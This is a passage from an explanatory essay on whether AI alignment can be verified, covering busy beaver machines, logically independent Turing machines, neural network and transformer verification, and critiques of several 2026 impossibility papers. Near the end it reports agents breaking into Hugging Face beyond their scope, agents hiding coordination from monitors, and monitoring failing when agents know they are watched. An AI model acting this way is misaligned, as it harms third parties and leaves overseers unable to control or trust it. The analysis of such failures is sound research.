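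### Six states and Antihydra

The five-state result is good evidence for CSER's side, since a standard example of a difficult problem was settled by proof within a few years. But five-state machines have at most ten rules each, and adding one state makes the problem much harder, with a list of about 33 billion machines. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* gives 608 unresolved machines on 30 October 2026, counting equivalent ones once. There were 1,214 at the end of February, according to BusyBeaverWiki's report for that month. AI has contributed far more to the six-state problem than it did to the five-state proof, and AI solvers made much of September's progress, according to that month's BusyBeaverWiki report.

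One of the unresolved machines is Antihydra, whose halting depends on a sequence of whole numbers that starts with 8. Each even number n is followed by 3n/2, and each odd n by (3n − 1)/2, so the sequence begins 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135, 202. Antihydra halts if and only if, at some point, the sequence so far contains more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. If odd and even numbers turn up like heads and tails, the chance that this will ever happen is below 1 in 10^224,000,000, as Blanchard and colleagues calculate. Proving that it never happens is hard because the problem resembles the Collatz conjecture, a notoriously difficult problem about a similar sequence.

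CSER's researchers wrote that it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle. Antihydra makes this less reassuring because nobody designed it to be difficult. It turned up in 2024 among the machines that the deciders couldn't settle, though it isn't known to be unpredictable in principle, since there may be a proof of whether it halts that nobody has found yet. Training also finds neural networks by search, and nobody writes them to be understood. Engineers' success with their own code may therefore be a poor guide to trained networks, which is why Melo and colleagues want designers to build the guarantees into the architecture before training begins.

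### Programs that standard set theory cannot settle

For some machines, the usual axioms of mathematics, Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), can't prove whether the machine halts. Consider a machine that goes through all possible proofs in ZF and halts if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If ZF is consistent, the machine runs forever. But a ZF proof that it runs forever would also prove that ZF is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent theory of this strength can prove its own consistency. If ZF is also sound, it can't prove the false statement that the machine halts, so it can't prove either answer.

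The first explicit machine whose behaviour standard set theory can't settle had 7,910 states. Yedidia and Aaronson (2016) described it in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, relying on an unpublished result by the logician Harvey Friedman. Others have since found much smaller machines, which search directly for a contradiction in set theory. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* lists one with 432 states from August 2025 and four smaller ones from an eleven-day period in October 2026. The last, which Vladimir Reshetnikov found and formalised with Claude, has 215 states. Since ZF is strong enough for the five-state proof, the smallest machine it can't settle has between 6 and 215 states. Aaronson conjectures that 20 states are enough.

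So we can't always verify a particular program from a given set of axioms, though stronger axioms can help. Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, can't prove that one 372-state machine never halts, but the set theory ZF can. theHigherGeometer (2026) describes a 192-state machine from November 2026 that halts only if New Foundations, another set theory, is inconsistent. If New Foundations is consistent, it can't prove that this machine runs forever, but the stronger ZF can.

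Suppose someone connected the 215-state machine, which halts only if ZF contains a contradiction, to a valve that releases poison gas if the machine halts. If ZF is consistent, no engineer could prove in ZF that this device is safe. But a contradiction in ZF would make it possible to prove anything, including that a dangerous device is safe. Anyone who relies on safety proofs in ZF therefore already assumes that ZF is consistent, and under that assumption the valve stays shut.

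## Later impossibility proofs on neural networks, self-modification and Gödel's theorem

The main way around the 2021 proof is to verify particular or restricted systems. In 2026 several authors argued that this does not work either, using results about neural networks, self-modifying programs and unprovable truths.

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argued that no verifier can be sound, complete and fast at once. "Fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size, such as its square or cube. Agarwal calls the result a trilemma because any two of the three properties are possible together. A solver that works through every case is sound and complete but may take exponentially long. A verifier that gives up on hard cases can be sound and fast, but it is incomplete. One that certifies everything is fast and complete, since it never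 rejects a safe system, but it is worthless because it also certifies every unsafe one.

### Why neural networks are hard to check

Each unit in an ordinary feed-forward network multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results and a constant, and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. A typical safety question is whether any input in a given range produces a forbidden output. Agarwal relies on a 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues that this question is *NP-complete*. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is easy to check, but nobody knows a method that finds solutions quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

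*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) revisits the first half of that proof. Once we know which units are switched off, the rest of the network only adds numbers and multiplies them by constants, and standard methods solve such linear problems quickly. But there are 2^n possible on/off combinations for n units.

The problem is hard because a network can encode a logic puzzle that is a standard NP-complete problem. The puzzle is to choose which letters are true so that every statement in a list, such as "a or b or not c", is true. Each letter becomes an input between 0 and 1, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For the statement above, one unit computes max(0, 1 − a − b − (1 − c)), which for inputs of 0 and 1 is 0 if the statement is true and 1 if it is false. For each letter, two more units compute max(0, a) − max(0, 2a − 1), which is 0 if a is exactly 0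 or 1 and positive in between. The network outputs the sum of these penalties. It outputs 0 on some input if and only if the puzzle has a solution, so a fast procedure for checking networks would solve every such puzzle fast.

This is a statement about the worst case, and it doesn't hold for every non-trivial property, although Agarwal applies it to "any non-trivial alignment property". Whether a network outputs a positive number when all its inputs are 0 is a non-trivial property, and running the network once on those inputs is enough to check it.

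Verifiers also work on many networks in practice. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual contest in which each tool receives a network, an exact property and a time limit. A tool scores 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, nothing for "unknown" and minus 150 for a wrong answer. The winner, α,β-CROWN, calculates bounds on the output for a whole region of inputs and, when the bounds are too loose, splits the problem into cases. Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem. One difficulty is that many tools assume exact arithmetic but computers round numbers, so the verdict can depend on rounding when an output is very close to the limit set by the property.

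### Language models and Turing-completeness

For Turing-complete systems, Agarwal uses Rice's theorem instead of NP-completeness and concludes that alignment is undecidable. Whether this applies to language models depends on the length of their *context window*, the stretch of recent text from which a model computes the next token. Li and Wang (2025) proved in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* that a transformer (the usual architecture of language models) of fixed size can simulate any Turing machine if its window is long enough. The window serves as the machine's tape, so it must grow with the memory the computation needs.

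A deployed model has a fixed context window, so a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of 100,000 tokens has 10^500,000 possible full windows. If it always picks the most likely next token, its text must eventually end or start repeating itself, as on any computer with fixed memory, so one can in principle decide whether it ever stops. Agarwal accepts in a remark that deployed language models are not strictly Turing-complete and that the NP-hardness result is the one that applies to them.

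A decidable problem can still be impractical to solve. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) proves that no algorithm can decide, for every idealised transformer that classifies text, whether the transformer accepts at least one text. Limiting the length of the text or the number of bits per number makes the question decidable. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) shows that, under standard assumptions, every algorithm that answers this question for simplified transformers with a fixed number of bits needs doubly exponential time in the worst case.

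The reason is that a small transformer can check a very long count. Bergsträßer and colleagues constructed transformers whose size grows only polynomially with n, but whose shortest accepted text has at least 2^(2^n) symbols. For n = 6 that is about 18 billion billion symbols, far more than any context window holds. Sälzer and colleagues found that the problem drops to NP-complete when the maximum length counts as part of the problem's size. The doubly exponential cases therefore matter little for real models, but Bergsträßer and colleagues describe transformers as "largely out of reach" of practical verification.

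### A verifier that can read the parameters

Agarwal's second argument is that a fast verifier can run a system on only finitely many inputs, and some misaligned system may behave just like an aligned one on all of them.

The example is a system with one parameter θ between 0 and 1. Given an input x between 0 and 1, it outputs 1 if x is greater than θ and 0 otherwise. It counts as aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95% of the inputs, so θ must be at most 0.05. A system with θ = 0.04 is aligned and one with θ = 0.06 is not, but their outputs differ only on inputs between 0.04 and 0.06. If every test falls outside that interval, the verifier receives identical outputs and must give both systems the same verdict. A sound verifier must reject the second system, so it also rejects the first and is therefore incomplete.

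This holds for a verifier that sees only outputs. A verifier that can read θ only has to check whether θ ≤ 0.05 to be sound, complete and fast for every system of this kind. Agarwal's definition gives the verifier the system itself, so the proof doesn't cover all the verifiers that the definition allows. Even a tester who sees only outputs can test x = 0.05, where the output is 1 if θ is below 0.05 and 0 otherwise. This gives the right verdict for every system except the one with θ exactly 0.05. Agarwal also calculates that a tester with n tests must wrongly reject a range of aligned systems at least 1/(2(n + 1)) wide, but the calculation places the limit for alignment in the widest gap left by the tests, after the tester has chosen them.

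Agarwal's experiment used a verifier that reads the network's parameters. The network had two inputs and 32 hidden units, and Agarwal trained it to output at least 0.5 throughout the square where both inputs lie between 0.5 and 1. The verifier calculates bounds on each unit's value, layer by layer. It certified a region that covers 49% of the square and contains infinitely many inputs, but it was inconclusive on larger regions.

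The method's rough arithmetic is enough to cause this failure, which Agarwal takes as confirmation of the second argument. The method ignores how the units' values depend on each other, so for x − x with x between 0 and 1 it gives a range from −1 to 1, although the result is always 0. An exact check of this network would be easy. Each hidden unit switches on or off along a line in the plane of inputs, and 32 lines cut a plane into at most 529 pieces. The network is linear on each piece, so it is enough to check the corners.

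The trilemma still holds if NP-complete problems have no fast solution, because checking networks is NP-complete. Every sound and fast verifier must then reject some safe networks, but engineers are free to build a network that the verifier accepts.

### One finite system and all finite systems

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replied to the proposal by Melo and colleagues to build AI from parts that always halt. The reply uses a theorem about *finite structures* that the logician Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950. A finite structure consists of finitely many objects and the relations between them, such as a computer with a fixed amount of memory together with all its possible states. For any one finite structure, an algorithm can check whether a logical sentence is true by going through all the objects.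 Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can list exactly the sentences that are true in every finite structure, which also means that no algorithm can decide whether any given sentence is one of them.

The proof is a reduction from the halting problem. For any Turing machine M, one can write a sentence that describes a complete run of M by specifying a grid of moments and tape squares, the starting tape, a rule for each step and a moment at which M halts. If M halts, its run fits into a finite structure that satisfies the sentence. If M never halts, no finite structure satisfies the sentence, so its negation is true in every finite structure. An algorithm that listed all sentences true in every finite structure could therefore be used to list every machine that never halts, which no algorithm can do.

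Gumbau Mezquita accepts that one fixed finite system is decidable, though checking it may take far too long, but argues that an AI that rewrites itself needs a guarantee for each finite configuration it turns into. This is a fair objection to the claim that halting alone makes alignment decidable, though that claim already fails when running time has no fixed limit. The objection doesn't apply to a system with fixed memory, because a program that rewrites itself still can't leave the computer's finite set of possible states.

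Trakhtenbrot's theorem also does not rule out proofs about all finite structures at once. For example, "If the objects stand in a line, one of them comes last" is true in every finite structure, and a short proof by induction covers every size.

### Safety under self-modification

Gumbau Mezquita's main theorem is about programs that change. An *update* is an algorithm that takes the code of any program and outputs the code of its successor. Safety is a semantic property, and the theorem has three conditions:

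- A program that never outputs anything counts as unsafe.
- If two programs compute the same function, so do their successors.
- The successor of a program that never outputs anything is unsafe, and at least one safe program has an unsafe successor.

Under these conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the update preserves its status as safe or unsafe. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping this status. The second condition makes the property semantic. The third makes it non-trivial, because the program without outputs keeps its status and some safe program becomes unsafe.

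The theorem is correct, but Gumbau Mezquita draws a much stronger corollary from it. The corollary is that no algorithm can decide whether the next program will be safe, even if we know the current one is, and that we can certify lasting safety only for a system that has stopped changing what it computes. A small counterexample refutes both parts.

Let programs take a whole number n, starting from 0, and output a whole number. A program counts as safe if it gives an output for every n and the output is never greater than n. If the current program computes g, its successor first computes g(1). If g(1) is 0, the successor outputs n + 1. Otherwise it outputs 0 when n = 0 and g(n − 1) + 1 for every other n.

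This update meets all the conditions. A program that never outputs anything is unsafe, and its successor gets stuck computing g(1), so it never outputs anything either. The successor depends only on the values of g. The program that always outputs 0 is safe, but its successor outputs n + 1, which is unsafe.

Now start with the program that outputs the smaller of n and 1, written min(n, 1).

| Program | n = 0 | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 |
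|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(n, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| min(n, 2) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| min(n, 3) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| min(n, 4) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Each program in the table is the successor of the one above it, and the series continues forever. Each program computes a different function from the one before it, but all of them are safe because min(n, k) is never greater than n. So a two-line proof is enough to show that this system will always be safe, even though it never stops changing.

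Predicting the next step is also easy for any safe program. If g is safe, computing g(1) always finishes and gives 0 or 1. The successor is unsafe if the result is 0 and safe if it is 1, since g(n − 1) + 1 is then at most n. This doesn't contradict the theorem, whose proof relies on programs that nobody knows to be safe.

These programs are nothing like an AGI, but the corollary is supposed to hold for every update that meets the conditions. More useful systems can also change without becoming unsafe in this sense. Suppose a fixed outer program applies a step counter and a judge, as Melo and colleagues propose, and outputs 0 whenever the inner code takes more than a million steps or gives a result greater than n. The agent can then replace the inner code with any program, and the system stays safe as long as the agent can't alter the outer program. Gumbau Mezquita grants that the theorem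 may not apply when designers restrict the permitted updates, but says this sacrifices self-improvement. In this example, the system loses only results that are too large or take too long.

Gumbau Mezquita also rejects having one AGI supervise another, arguing that a supervisor able to check an AGI would have to be a self-modifying AGI too, and would itself need a supervisor. But a checker needn't modify itself or be as capable as the system it checks. Lean, for example, checks proofs that Claude has found without modifying itself, and it has none of Claude's ability to find them.

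According to a further theorem, every bounded verifier that accepts good evidence can be wrong forever about some changing system that behaves well on the inputs the verifier checks and badly on others. As in Agarwal's second argument, the verifier has access only to outputs. A proof about the program itself can cover every input without running it, as the proof that min(n, k) never exceeds n does.

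### Unprovable truths and competing agents

In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) claim to prove mathematically that misalignment is inevitable. They had set out the argument in a 2025 preprint, *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem*. They argue that an AGI must be able to carry out any computation, so by Gödel's theorem any formal framework for it leaves some truths unprovable. The AGI will come across such truths and have to rely on rules of thumb or outside data, and may then behave unpredictably. Adding constraints only produces a larger framework, which is also incomplete.

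Gödel's theorem shows that some truths about such a system are unprovable in the framework, but its safety need not be one of them. Take again the program S, which can run any machine T on any input I but outputs only "done". For some T and I, S never finishes, but a given sound set of axioms cannot prove that it doesn't. The same axioms can easily prove that S never outputs anything except "done", because its code contains no other output. An unprovable statement also doesn't make a system unpredictable. For example, a program might search for a proof for an hour and do nothing if it finds none, and its users would know what to expect.

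The preprint's second argument is a reduction from halting. For any machine M, Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues describe an agent that simulates M, varies its output until M halts, and then keeps its output constant. A general method for deciding whether such agents settle down would therefore solve the halting problem. They extend this result to "any LLM AI agent", but the reduction only rules out a single method that works for every agent. An agent that always answers "yes", for example, has settled down, and anyone can see this from its code. They also conclude that nobody can steer an AI's behaviour, but steering doesn't require this prediction. An operator can cut off the constructed agent after a thousand steps and fix its output without knowing whether M would have halted.

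Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues consider control impossible and instead propose competing agents with different goals, so that none can dominate. They argue in the preprint that the probability of all agents turning harmful together falls exponentially with the number of agents. If each of five agents independently has a 10% chance of turning harmful, the chance that all five do is 1 in 100,000. But the chance that at least one does is about 41%, so the proposal depends on the others being able and willing to stop it.

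Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues had language models debate ten ethical topics and analysed 1,029 comments. A human provocateur joined the proprietary models, while two subversive models joined the open ones. The open models changed their opinions more often and produced a wider range of views, though this may be partly because the provocateurs differed. The experiments didn't test whether one agent would restrain another, and a variety of opinions in a debate doesn't show that it would.

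Independence is doubtful too. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) describes the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, but continued: "task impossible, peers doing it." The presence of other agents encouraged the harmful behaviour here, though these agents came from one company and worked on similar tasks, and agents with different goals might have behaved differently.

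### The 2021 proof as an argument against monitoring

Großmann's paper, from November 2026, uses the result of Alfonseca and colleagues against monitors as well as verifiers. It cites them as having shown that no algorithm can always tell, while a sufficiently expressive system is running, whether one of its actions will do harm. But Alfonseca and colleagues' theorem concerns verdicts given before a run starts, so it doesn't rule out monitors that block forbidden actions as the program attempts them. Großmann's reading fits harm done through persuasion better, though the main obstacle there is predicting people.

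Großmann's better evidence comes from work on actual monitors. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found in 2026 that classifiers meant to detect malicious instructions hidden in an agent's input did little better than chance on attacks that manipulate the context. Other researchers found that agents can hide their coordination in innocent-looking messages, and that monitoring becomes less reliable when agents know they are being monitored. These are failures to recognise harm, and better detectors might reduce them.

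Großmann cites Agarwal as well as Bergsträßer and colleagues on verification, but grants that these are worst-case results. They don't imply "that every restricted system or alignment property is hard to verify", and narrow alignment problems may be solvable under restricted conditions. Großmann objects to the hope for a general procedure that could certify alignment wherever people deploy a system.
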